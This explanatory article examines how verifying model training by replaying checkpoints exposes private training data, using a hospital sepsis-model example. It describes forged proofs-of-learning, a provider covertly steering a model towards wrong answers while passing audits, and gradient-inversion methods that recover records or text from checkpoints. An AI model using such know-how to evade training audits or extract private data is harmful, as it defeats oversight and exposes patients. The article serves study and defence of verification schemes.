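# Training-data privacy when a model is verified by replaying its training

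## What does it mean to check a model by replaying its training?

Replay is a way to test a claim about how someone trained a machine-learning model. The trainer keeps a record of the training run, and a second party, the verifier, reruns part of it and checks whether the result is the same. The verifier might be a court, a regulator, an auditor, a customer or another computer in a network. The best-known version dates from 2021, and new versions were still appearing in November 2026.

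Replaying a model's training requires the training data, which may be private. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' charts to predict who will develop sepsis, then sells the model to other hospitals. It says it used only the charts of patients who had agreed to this. To check that claim by repeating the training, a regulator needs the charts, but the hospital told those patients that nobody outside would read them. The hospital would have to break its promise of confidentiality to the patients who consented in order to show that it used only their charts.

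### What there is to replay

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a few records, a batch, and runs them through the model. It then works out the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Next it computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Then it moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

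Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁)

Here W stands for the weights, L for the average loss over the batch, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and a run can last hundreds of epochs. Trainers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run, if only to recover from crashes. The steps between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment.

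Replay is possible because, in the formula, the new weights depend only on the old weights, the batch and the settings. A verifier who has a checkpoint can start there and ignore everything earlier. (In practice, the checkpoint must also include the running averages that modern training methods keep, the state of the random number generator and other such data.) The records are hard to leave out because L is the loss *on the batch*, so the verifier can't compute the gradient without the batch.

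### Proof-of-learning, step by step

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) built a protocol on this idea in *Proof-of-Learning*, partly to deal with stolen models. A thief who copies the final weights can claim to have trained them, so the real owner needs a way to show who did the training. A proof-of-learning is a record of the path from the starting weights to the final ones, which a verifier can test at any points it chooses.

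While training, the trainer fills in a transcript with four kinds of entry:

- the weights, saved every k steps;
- the index numbers of the records in each batch;
- a "signature" of those records, meaning a short fingerprint that fixes their content;
- the settings, such as the learning rate and the model's architecture.

The trainer then encrypts the transcript with the verifier's public key, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The encryption is meant to stop a thief from copying the transcript and claiming it as their own. It does not protect the transcript from the verifier, who can decrypt it.

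In a dispute, the verifier decrypts the transcript and first checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, the verifier runs a statistical test to see whether the first checkpoint looks like a draw from the stated distribution. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a transcript too. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved in each segment and picks the few segments with the largest moves in every epoch. For each one, it obtains the records, checks them against the signatures, loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment and reruns the k steps. The segment passes if the result is close enough to the trainer's next checkpoint.

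Picking the largest moves assumes that people will cheat in the easiest way, by joining a short genuine run to the stolen weights. This leaves one enormous jump in the middle. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, an epoch had 390 steps. A verifier that checked one random step per epoch would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump, while one that checked the largest move in each epoch would find it. A forger who knows the rule can hide the jump behind other large but legitimate moves, so the paper also suggests a few random checks.

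A replay may only come "close enough" to the original because computers round numbers, and the rounded result can depend on the order of addition. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training, split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split them differently. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can accumulate because each training step builds on the last.

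Jia and colleagues measured how far rounding error makes repeated training runs diverge. They repeated the full training of a small image classifier with the same starting weights, batches and settings. The second copy was 0.955 times as far from the first as an unrelated model trained from scratch. When they repeated single steps instead, the figure was 0.001. So a verifier has to replay training in short segments, rather than rerun all of it and compare the final weights. It also has to accept any result within a tolerance set above the rounding error and well below the distance between unrelated models. Replaying segments requires the intermediate checkpoints, which can themselves reveal information about the training data.

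For private data, the paper describes lazy verification. The trainer publishes the signatures of its batches but withholds the records unless someone disputes the model, in which case it hands over the records for the segments under test. The trainer has to publish the signatures first because otherwise a dishonest trainer could publish an invented transcript and, once challenged, look for data that happened to fit it.

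Lazy verification would help our hospital somewhat by postponing the disclosure. The patients' charts stay at the hospital until the regulator asks for them, but the regulator then reads them, and over a long training run the requested segments can add up to most of the dataset. Jia and colleagues list the need to share training data as their first limitation. They suggest that the two parties could use multi-party computation, a family of methods for computing jointly on inputs that each side keeps secret, though this would add some overhead.

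### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The signatures rely on hash functions, which nearly every scheme of this kind uses. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string. With a sound hash function, it is practically impossible to find two different files that give the same string.

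That makes a hash useful as a commitment. The hospital can publish the hash of a chart today and show the chart next year, and anyone can confirm that it is the same chart. The commitment fixes the data but may not hide them. Charts are often easy to guess, and someone with a guess can hash it and see if the strings match. The usual remedy is to mix a long random number, called a salt, into the file before hashing it. As long as the salt stays secret, checking guesses this way is infeasible, and the result is called a hiding commitment. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a recent scheme for checking outsourced training, uses a fresh 256-bit salt for the record of every training step.

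A Merkle tree extends this to a large collection. The hospital hashes every chart, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. The root commits the hospital to all the charts. To show later that one chart belonged to the collection, the hospital reveals that chart and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the hashes up to the root. For a million charts, this takes about twenty hashes, and the hospital doesn't have to show any of the other charts.

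Trees like this let a trainer open only what the verifier asks for. They don't control what happens to the records once they are opened, and the verifier needs the actual records to replay the training.

### What people want to prove

Ownership was one of the two original uses, and outsourced training was the other. A customer pays a provider, or strangers who pool their machines, to train a model and wants to know that they did it properly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education start-up that hires a company to adapt a large language model to the start-up's teaching material. The company could skip some of the training to save money. It could also add misinformation or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

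Scientists have a related worry about each other's results, and *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a replay check for published research. A second scientist reruns randomly chosen segments of the original training, using the data the first scientist declared.

Other claims, including the hospital's, concern the data themselves. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named the problem of verifying such claims "proof-of-training-data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They had several verifiers in mind: customers who want to know what they are buying, regulators who want to know whether a developer followed the rules, and states that may one day want to check each other's promises about military AI. These verifiers might check how much data and computing power went into a model, or whether the data included, say, texts on writing software exploits.

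Their definition requires the verifier to accept with high probability if the trainer reports its data truthfully, and to reject with high probability if the trainer reports any other dataset, whatever feasible amount of computation the trainer puts into the lie. The second requirement is much stricter than proof-of-learning, where a forgery is harmless if it takes at least as much computation as honest training, because a thief would gain nothing from it. A hospital that had used forbidden charts might willingly do twice the computation to hide the fact.

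So Choi and colleagues have to rule out a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same weights. They do it with hashes. The trainer hashes every record d₁, d₂, … and hashes the results together with a small random number r of its own choosing:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ r)

(H is the hash function and ∘ means "followed by".) The number s determines the starting weights and the order in which training goes through the records. If the trainer later changes a single record, s changes, so the starting weights and the whole order change too, and the altered dataset no longer fits the checkpoints. A verifier can recompute s from the hashes without reading any records.

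The rest of the protocol does need them. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript consisting of the data, the training code and the checkpoints. The verifier runs statistical tests that take little compute to check whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent exposure to the data reportedly used just before it, then replays any segment that looks suspicious. These tests can miss the hospital's case, in which the trainer uses all the declared records plus some undeclared ones. The declared records leave their usual traces, and the verifier can't test for records it doesn't have. Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, by secretly mixing 5% computer code into one segment of ordinary web text. The statistical test did not detect the addition, but replaying the segment did, because the rerun ended up measurably far from the reported checkpoint.

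That is a good argument for replay, but it has limits. A trainer can still add a modest amount of data in a few segments without being caught, and the paper states that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. By the same reasoning, a few dozen charts from patients who refused would probably go unnoticed, even though the regulator would have read a great many other patients' charts while looking for them.

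The paper explicitly assumes that the trainer can give the verifier sensitive material, including training data and weights, and that the verifier "is trusted to keep it secure". It leaves protecting the data from the verifier to future work.

### Newer schemes, same access

Later researchers have worked mostly on the tolerance. It gives a dishonest trainer some scope to cheat, and it rules out comparing checkpoints by their hashes, since a difference in the last digit of one weight produces a completely different hash.

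In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues eliminated the differences in results between types of GPU. In their scheme, the trainer computes with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds each intermediate result. When a value is close to the line between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer logs which way it was rounded. An auditor with a different type of GPU copies the logged choices and gets the same results. Across three types of GPU, they obtained identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

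The paper calls the approach optimistic because everyone accepts the trainer's result unless the client calls in an auditor. The auditor then repeats the entire training, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of its checkpoints and compares its root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the two parties work down their trees, halving the range each time, until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand checkpoints. A judge can then settle the dispute by recomputing only the short stretch of training that leads to that checkpoint. The method is elegant, but it is worse for privacy than proof-of-learning because the auditor needs all of the data. The paper notes that a cryptographic proof would have kept the client's data secret and made a trusted auditor unnecessary, but it defends its choice on grounds of speed.

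Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, instead kept the rounding differences and looked for a sharper way to tell them from cheating. In their setting, a model owner hires an untrusted provider to adapt an existing model. The owner first publishes the initial model, the dataset, the settings and the order of the data, with Merkle roots on a blockchain to fix the contents of the large files. The provider trains the model and commits to its checkpoints before a random draw selects the segments it must open to a committee, whose members rerun them. The committee computes a gradient at the provider's weights and another at its own, then compares the two gradients entry by entry rather than measuring the distance between the weights. The permitted differences are based on honest runs on ten kinds of GPU.

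Comparing gradients seems to catch attacks that comparing weights misses. Su and colleagues acted as a provider that nudged a language model towards chosen wrong answers while staying within what the check allowed. With segments of 2,000 steps, every such attack on that model passed a check based on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, but none passed the gradient test. In a projected run of a million steps with 5% of the segments audited, the whole verification scheme would add only 14.3% to the computation.

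None of this would help the hospital, because the dataset is part of the public task before training begins. The paper states that OVIG offers no data privacy during audits.

Xia and colleagues also aim for exact agreement, but on larger models. With deterministic settings and matching hardware, they replayed 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights and reproduced every one to the last bit. Recording a run this way made training the 7-billion-weight model 13% to 50% slower. Their auditor may inspect the model, the checkpoints and the batches. A client that supplied the data and does its own auditing, such as a hospital checking a provider it rents computing power from, reads nothing it did not already have. But a new party sees the records if the client delegates the audit or if a regulator inspects the hospital.

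All the replay schemes above give the verifier what it needs to recompute the steps it picks. Other schemes try to keep the verifier away from the records altogether. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), for example, keeps the replays on the trainer's side and gives outsiders a signed record.

The number of steps a verifier must check depends on how much cheating it wants to catch. In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, if a trainer has fabricated a share s of its segments, k random checks catch it with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. When half the run is fake, seven checks catch it with a probability above 99%. When a tenth is fake, it takes 22 checks to reach 90%. For a rarer violation, where one step out of 200 would fail inspection, Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random draws will find it 5% of the time. A verifier with a fixed method can improve those odds only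 by checking more steps, and each step it checks gives it that step's batch of records.

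## How much training data does a replay check hand over?

Replaying one training step shows the verifier one batch of records, usually a tiny part of the dataset. But a verifier replays many steps, and a run of many epochs uses each record once per epoch, so each epoch gives the verifier another chance to see that record. Jia and colleagues derived a formula for how these chances add up under lazy verification, where the trainer reveals only the records in the segments being tested.

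### Counting the records

The formula needs four numbers:

- E, the number of epochs in the run;
- S, the number of steps in each epoch;
- k, the number of steps in each segment;
- Q, the number of segments the verifier checks in each epoch.

The verifier replays Qk of the S steps in an epoch, and each record appears in one of those S steps. If every record is equally likely to be in a replayed step, the verifier sees a given record with probability Qk/S and misses it with probability 1 − Qk/S. The record stays private only if the verifier misses it in all E epochs, which has probability (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ. So the verifier can expect to see this share of the dataset:

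1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

Suppose the regulator replays 5% of the hospital's training, so that Qk/S = 0.05. It has seen 5% of the charts after one epoch, about 40% after 10 epochs, and about 92% after 50. If the hospital has 40,000 charts, the regulator has seen about 37,000 of them after 50 epochs.

Much lighter checks also reveal a lot of the data. Jia and colleagues trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. Their check for a thief who has joined two training runs together replays only the largest step in each epoch. This takes about 0.25% of the computation used in training, but by their formula it reveals 40% of the pictures to the verifier. They also found that one checkpoint per epoch is enough, and many trainers save that many anyway. Each segment between checkpoints is then a whole epoch, so the first replay reveals the entire dataset.

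If a light check replays x epochs' worth of steps in total, the verifier sees roughly 1 − e⁻ˣ of the records. One epoch's worth of replay, spread over a long run, reveals 63% of them, and three epochs' worth reveals 95%.

If training makes only one pass through the data (one epoch), the verifier sees only the data it replays. Developers of large language models often use most of their text just once, so light checks disclose a small percentage of it, though that can still be a large amount. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for slightly less than one epoch and saved 18 checkpoints. Replaying one segment between checkpoints discloses under 6% of the text, or about 490 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

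The assumption that every record is equally likely to come up is reasonable if the trainer reshuffles the data for each epoch and the verifier chooses at random what to replay. If some records are consistently more likely to come up than others, the verifier is almost certain to see those records, but it sees fewer different records in total than the formula gives because it keeps rereading the same ones. This may happen when the verifier picks the largest updates, since the model predicts unusual patients badly and a batch of them tends to move the weights further. Patients with rare conditions could therefore be more exposed than the average suggests.

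### The price of catching a cheat

A verifier that wants to protect the records will replay as few segments as it can, and that number depends on the cheating it hopes to catch. A segment is false if a replay of it would fail. If a share κ of the segments is false, n random checks will all miss them with a probability of about (1 − κ)ⁿ, by the formula of Nguyen and colleagues. Getting that probability below 5% takes roughly 3/κ checks, or about 300 if 1% of the segments are false.

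Cloud storage auditors use the same arithmetic to test whether a provider still holds a customer's files intact. *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability* (2012) gives 300 checks for 95% confidence and 460 for 99%.

The number of checks a verifier needs hardly depends on the length of the run, but the share of the data those checks open does. The table gives this share for a verifier that wants a 95% chance of catching a trainer that falsified 1% of its segments. In a single-epoch run with 10,000 segments, 300 checks open 3% of the records. With 1,000 segments, the verifier needs slightly fewer checks, about 260, because it never draws the same segment twice, but these open over a quarter of the records. More epochs increase the share further.

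| Epochs in the run | 10,000 segments in all | 1,000 segments in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 26% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 50 | 78% | nearly 100% |

In the middle row, a check with a 95% chance of hitting a false segment also has a 95% chance of opening any particular patient's chart. Ten of the 1,000 segments (1%) are false, and in a ten-epoch run each honest record also appears in ten segments. Because the check selects segments at random, it is equally likely to hit either group of ten.

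The rarer the cheating, the more data a verifier has to read to catch it. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) calculates that checking 300 of 1,000 stored files has a 97% chance of detecting damage if ten files are damaged. If only one is damaged, the chance equals the share of files checked, or 30%. So a verifier looking for one false segment in a single-epoch run has to read 95% of the data to be 95% sure of finding it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on tampering with compressed language models, proves the general rule that the number of spot-checks needed is inversely proportional to the number of altered pieces. It concludes that spot-checking is impractical when tampering is sparse enough, because the checker would have to redo nearly everything.

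The number of charts the regulator has to read therefore depends on how the hospital cheats. Suppose the hospital trains on its 40,000 charts in batches of 100, or 400 steps per epoch, and secretly adds the charts of 40 patients who refused. Suppose the regulator can also replay steps exactly, as Xia and colleagues did with matching hardware, so that a single extra chart makes a step fail. If the 40 charts land in 40 different batches in every epoch, a tenth of all steps are false. Replaying 29 random steps then gives the regulator a 95% chance of catching at least one false step and opens at most 2,900 charts.

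But a hospital that expects an audit can put all 40 charts into the same batch. Only one step in 400 is then false, so the regulator has to replay about 1,200 steps, or three epochs' worth, and sees 95% of all the training charts. If the hospital uses the 40 charts only once in the whole run, it benefits less from them, but the regulator would have to replay almost every step to find them.

Exact replay helps privacy here because it reveals small additions wherever they occur. With a looser tolerance, one undeclared chart in a batch of 100 might pass the check, and the regulator could read the whole dataset without noticing any of the 40 undeclared charts.

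Shorter segments can help too. If the cheating occupies one continuous stretch of the run, they divide that stretch into many false segments, and the verifier can find one by opening less data. But the trainer has to store more checkpoints, and checkpoints closer together reveal more about the records used between them.

### More audits and more auditors

Repeated audits add up in the same way as single checks. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which concerns proofs that a language model computed its answers correctly, gives the example of an audit that samples 3 of 161 pieces of the computation and has a 1.9% chance of finding a single bad one. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 160 such audits, or 480 draws, while a single larger audit would need only 153 draws because it would never pick the same piece twice.

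Repeating the audit of a training run therefore improves detection only if it discloses more data. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false segment, the verifier must open about 95% of the segments in total, however it spaces out the audits. Small audits take longer to reach that total and waste effort on segments the verifier has already seen.

Verifiers who don't trust one another may each run their own checks, which exposes more of the data. If ten regulators each draw their own 3% of a single-epoch run, together they open 26% of the records. They could instead divide the 300 checks and do 30 each. If one of them found a false segment, it could show that segment to the others, who would then read only those extra records. But they would have to trust each other about the segments that passed.

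In *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a blockchain that rewards people for training models, each verifier replays a few randomly chosen stages, and if one finds a dishonest stage, the others recheck it. Every verifier can download the whole training set as soon as it joins, before anyone has drawn a stage. This saves time when the data are public, but with the hospital's charts, each new verifier would mean another complete copy. In OVIG, the scheme of Su and colleagues, the whole committee checks the same draw of segments, so a larger committee exposes the same records to more people without opening more segments.

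The timing of the draw also affects disclosure. A trainer that knows which segments the verifier will pick can train those honestly and fake the rest, so the draw has to stay secret until the trainer has committed to its checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues take their random numbers from something that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the next block on a blockchain. The trainer commits to one epoch at a time, keeps the checkpoints for the segments that are drawn and deletes the others. The deletion is meant to save storage, but it also limits disclosure, because a second auditor can replay only the segments that the first one drew and so can't find anything that the first draw missed.

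### Choosing segments, and forging them

Checking the largest updates seems to ease this trade-off, because it detects more forgery per record opened than random checks do, as long as the forger doesn't adapt. In the picture experiments, it finds a forger's one false step after opening 40% of the records, whereas random checks would have to replay nearly all 78,000 steps to be confident of finding it.

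Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, were the first to forge a proof-of-learning with less computation than honest training requires. They made up a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen model, then altered the training images, invisibly to the eye, so that replaying the steps gave results within the tolerance.

A verifier trying to detect a forged proof could ask for more data. Zhang and colleagues imagine two hospitals that share patient data and train separate models. One produces a good model, and the other uses a forged proof to claim it. A verifier who doesn't know the original data can't tell which proof is real, but might compare the two datasets to see whether one is a doctored copy of the other. It would need both datasets to do this, including records in segments it never meant to replay. Even this might not settle the dispute.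 Zhang and colleagues split a set of pictures in half, trained a model on one half and forged a proof from the other. Neither half was a copy of the other, so comparing them would not have exposed the forgery.

The next attack appeared in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which all seven designers of proof-of-learning helped write. They found that Zhang and colleagues' forgery relied on long segments and a loose tolerance, and that it failed when they cut both by a factor of ten. They then built forgeries that took less computation. One defeats the largest-update rule in the way Jia and colleagues had foreseen. If the verifier checks the five largest updates in each epoch, the forger computes five large, genuine ones and fakes the rest. In their tests, the verifier always picked the genuine updates, so it opened as many records as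 before and learned nothing about the fake updates.

Fang and colleagues trace this to a gap in the theory. Checking part of a run proves the whole valid only if the part is representative, which they define as containing a false update whenever the run contains one. Nobody knows how to find a representative part smaller than the whole run, so a verifier that wants a guarantee has to replay everything, with all the data. A verifier that accepts a good chance of catching a false update can check parts at random, but the figures in the table then apply.

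The selection problem is the weakness that pushes verifiers towards reading more data, while others can be addressed without it. Another forgery by Fang and colleagues used updates so small that any error fitted inside the fixed tolerance, and it passed even when the verifier replayed every step. A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update stopped all the attacks known at the time and required no extra records, though Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future ones. Choi and colleagues' rule that the dataset determines the starting weights and the order of the data makes doctored records much harder to prepare, also without reducing privacy.

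### Testing a few records from each segment

Choi and colleagues avoid most of the replaying by testing a small sample of records. Their tests rely on a model predicting a record unusually well just after training on it, an effect that fades as training goes on. The verifier takes 1% of the records that the trainer says it used in a segment and computes the model's loss on them at the checkpoints before and after that segment. If the trainer did use those records, the loss should fall more on them than on other records.

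For comparison, the verifier also computes the loss on an equal number of training records from anywhere in the run, and on an equal number of records that the trainer kept out of training. That makes four loss calculations for every hundred records in the run. Each takes about a third as much compute as training on a record, because the verifier doesn't need the gradient. The total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the original training compute.

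The tests can also estimate how many of the declared records the trainer skipped. The verifier measures how much the loss fell on each set-aside record and finds the 10th percentile of those drops. If the trainer used all the declared records, far fewer than 10% of them should have drops below that threshold. If 2% do, the ratio of 2% to 10% suggests that the trainer skipped at most a fifth of the declared records. In experiments on GPT-2, this estimate reliably separated honest segments from those in which the trainer had skipped even a small share of the data.

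The disclosure is small for a single-epoch run. The verifier needs the hashes of all the records but the contents of only about 2% of the training data, plus some of the set-aside records. Choi and colleagues suggest arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree so that the trainer can reveal only those records. Over many epochs, fresh samples would add up as replayed batches do. At 2% per epoch, 50 epochs would reveal 64% of the data. But these tests work on individual records, so a verifier could instead draw one sample after the run and follow it through every epoch. A replay can't be limited this way because it needs every record in the batch. However, Choi and colleagues developed the tests on language models that see most of their data once or twice, and they warn that models trained for many epochs on less data may need different tests. The hospital's model is probably of that kind.

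The trainer still has to hand over every checkpoint and the training code. The tests remain weak at checking the hospital's actual claim because they rarely detect undeclared additions, as Liu and Sharma also point out.

However, the tests can narrow down where to replay. Extra records usually make the weights move further than in neighbouring segments, and the verifier can see that from the checkpoints alone. A trainer can hide the difference by skipping an equal number of declared records, but then the test for skipped records may flag the segment. If the trainer adds data evenly throughout the run, no segment stands out. The protocol therefore has the verifier replay a few random segments as well, and the trainer hands over every record in those segments. In the GPT-2 run, one such segment contains more of the training text than all the sampled tests combined.

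## What can be worked out from checkpoints and hashes alone?

Suppose the hospital gives the regulator its checkpoints, its settings and a hash of every chart, but not the charts themselves, as a trainer might under lazy verification before any dispute. The regulator can't replay a step without the charts. But it can still learn about them, because the charts used between two checkpoints determined how the weights changed. How much it learns depends mainly on the number of charts and steps between the checkpoints.

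### Reading a record from a single step

In plain gradient descent, anyone who has the weights before and after one step can rearrange the update formula to get the gradient g from the learning rate η:

g = (Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ) / η

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) calculated a gradient from the weights of a classifier of drawings. The result matched the gradient recorded during training, with a mean squared difference of 0.0.

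The gradient can contain the record in barely altered form. A single neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each number in the record by a weight, adds up the results and then adds one more adjustable number, called the bias. Training computes an error signal for the neuron, which is how fast the loss would rise if that total went up. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard equations, in which the gradient for the bias is the error signal and the gradient for each weight is the error signal times the input that the weight multiplies.

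Suppose a patient's chart consists of three scaled lab results, (2, −1, 3), the error signal is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. Then:

- the gradient for the weights is 0.5 × (2, −1, 3) = (1, −0.5, 1.5), and for the bias it is 0.5;
- the weights change by −0.1 × (1, −0.5, 1.5) = (−0.1, 0.05, −0.15);
- the bias changes by −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05.

The regulator can compare checkpoints to see how the weights and the bias changed. Dividing the changes in the weights by the change in the bias gives (2, −1, 3), which is the patient's chart. The error signal and the learning rate cancel out, so the regulator doesn't need to know either.

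This works for any neuron in the first layer whose error signal isn't zero. In a later layer, the division gives that layer's input, which is a processed version of the record. Consistent with this, Mazzone and colleagues found that attacks that reconstruct inputs rely heavily on the first layers, while membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) relies more on the last ones. A trainer could hinder one attack or the other by withholding some layers, but then nobody could replay a training step.

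A second record in the batch prevents exact recovery. Suppose the other chart is (0, 4, 1), with an error signal of 0.25. Its gradient is (0, 1, 0.25) for the weights and 0.25 for the bias. The step uses the average of the two gradients, which is (0.5, 0.25, 0.875) for the weights and 0.375 for the bias. The same division now gives about (1.33, 0.67, 2.33). This is a weighted average of the two charts and matches neither patient's results. The first chart counts for two thirds of it because its error signal is twice as large.

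But a network has many neurons, each with its own error signals, so each gives a different weighted average of the same two charts. These averages and the two real charts all lie on one plane through the origin in the three-dimensional space of possible charts. A chart from outside the batch almost certainly doesn't lie on that plane, so a regulator that already has a chart from somewhere else can test whether it was in the batch. The test stops working once the number of records in the batch reaches the number of values in each record, because the averages can then fill the whole space.

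### Recovering text from a language model's gradients

Language models leave more room for this kind of test, since they represent each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers have studied such attacks, known as gradient inversion, mostly in federated learning, where several parties train a joint model by sending a server gradients instead of their data. The server holds the same information that a verifier can compute from two checkpoints one step apart. In some of the strongest attacks, the server tampers with the model before the other parties train it. A verifier who receives finished checkpoints can't do that, so only attacks that rely solely on the observed gradients matter here.

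The general method is trial and error. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) writes it as a search for the batch B that makes this distance as small as possible:

D(∇L(B), ∇L(B\*))

Here B\* is the real batch, whose gradient the attacker has, and D measures the distance between two gradients. The attacker starts with random data, computes its gradient and keeps adjusting the data until its gradient matches that of B\*.

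This works better for pictures than for text, because a pixel, unlike a word, can change slightly. An earlier attack called DAGER therefore used a version of the plane test. It went through the model's vocabulary and kept the tokens whose lists of numbers fitted the space revealed by the gradient. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced this yes-or-no test with a gradual search, which copes better with imprecise gradients. In tests on Gemma-3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, the original and recovered texts had 99% of their tokens in common when the batch held four texts of 16 tokens, and 92% when it held eight. Rounding the gradients to 16 bits reduced the result for four texts only to 94.5%, while DAGER's fell to zero. The attack also worked with small amounts of added noise. It assumes that the attacker knows the length of each text, which a training log may not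 contain.

*SOMP*, by Li and Li (2026), recovered longer texts. They used the gradient to collect plausible tokens and assembled these into candidate sentences with a language model's help. They then computed each candidate's gradient and looked for the small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. They tried this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, with film reviews of up to 512 tokens. The token overlap was 99.5% for a single review, 94% for a batch of four and 88% for a batch of eight, and they still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128. For a batch of 16 reviews on the much smaller GPT-2, the attack took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

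Reconstructed text can score highly and still contain errors that matter. In one of Li and Li's examples, a reviewer who could not stay "indifferent" to a director's films became one who could not stay "different". A similar error in a medical chart could reverse a diagnosis, although the attacker would probably still recognise the patient.

Batches in large training runs are far bigger than these. Kalikman and colleagues' attack loses its signal as the number of tokens in the batch approaches the number of values the model uses to represent each token. GPT-2's smallest version uses 768 values per token, and Choi and colleagues trained it on 491,520 tokens per step, or 640 times as many. With that many tokens, the averages fill the whole space, so the test rules nothing out. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model on a smaller dataset, is much more exposed because it often uses batches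 of a few texts. It is also a common way to train on private data.

### Many steps, and optimizers with a memory

Trainers rarely save a checkpoint after every step. Choi and colleagues saved one every 1,000 steps, so the difference between two checkpoints was the sum of 1,000 updates, each computed on a different batch and at slightly different weights. The attacker doesn't have the weights in between. *NL-SME* (2025) notes that the summed update may not point in the same direction as a gradient computed at the first checkpoint.

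Li and Li nevertheless recovered text after many steps. They trained GPT-2 for repeated passes over one party's film reviews, four at a time, before looking at the weights. The token overlap was 99% after 2 passes and 96% after 20. The learning rate was so small that the weights probably hardly moved, in which case the sum of the updates would have been much like one gradient over all the reviews. These steps also reused the same data, whereas an ordinary segment brings in new records at every step. The result therefore applies more to a clinic that fine-tunes a model on a few dozen letters than to a developer training on billions of words.

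Verifiers prefer short training segments between checkpoints because they make the check more accurate. But shorter segments also reduce privacy, since they are closer to the one-step case, in which the gradient is easy to calculate from the checkpoints.

Most language models also use a more complicated update rule than plain gradient descent, usually Adam. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and combines them to decide how far to move the weight. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) explains that an attacker who sees only the weights can't recover the gradient of a single step under Adam. The first step is a partial exception, because there are no earlier gradients to average. Each weight then moves up or down by about the learning rate, which reveals whether its gradient was positive or negative.

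A verifier who replays training also has the running averages, though, since a complete checkpoint includes them. They take up twice as much space as the weights themselves, according to *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026). And they give the gradient away. At each step, Adam updates the first average, m, as follows:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

The constant β is usually 0.9. With two checkpoints one step apart, the only unknown is the gradient:

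gₜ = (mₜ − β · mₜ₋₁) / (1 − β)

If each step keeps 90% of the old running average of a weight's gradients, and that average goes from 0.40 to 0.41 in one step, the new gradient was (0.41 − 0.9 × 0.40) / 0.1 = 0.5. Even a single checkpoint contains a blend of recent gradients, with the last ten steps making up about 65% of the total. The trainer can avoid this exposure while the verifier is only running Choi and colleagues' statistical tests. Those tests compute losses, which requires the weights but not the running averages, so the trainer can withhold the averages until the verifier picks a segment to replay.

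The update rule also affects how well training data can be reconstructed from a finished model. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) reconstructed training pictures from single checkpoints of small image classifiers. Models trained with Adam leaked the least. Those trained with plain gradient descent leaked more, and those trained with Muon, a newer method, leaked the most in the main experiments, though Muon's rank depended on the training setup.

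### Searching public text for a match

An attacker who can't reconstruct the training data may still find other data that serve the same purpose in training. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used only two checkpoints, an existing language model and a fine-tuned version of it. Many developers publish both but keep the fine-tuning data private.

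The method searches a large collection of public text for documents that would have pushed the first set of weights towards the second. The fine-tuned model labels each document, for example as sports or business news. The attacker computes the document's gradient and measures how well the resulting training step lines up with the difference between the two models. The method adds one document at a time, choosing whichever best aligns the combined step with that difference. Picking the documents with the best individual scores works badly because they tend to be near-copies of one another.

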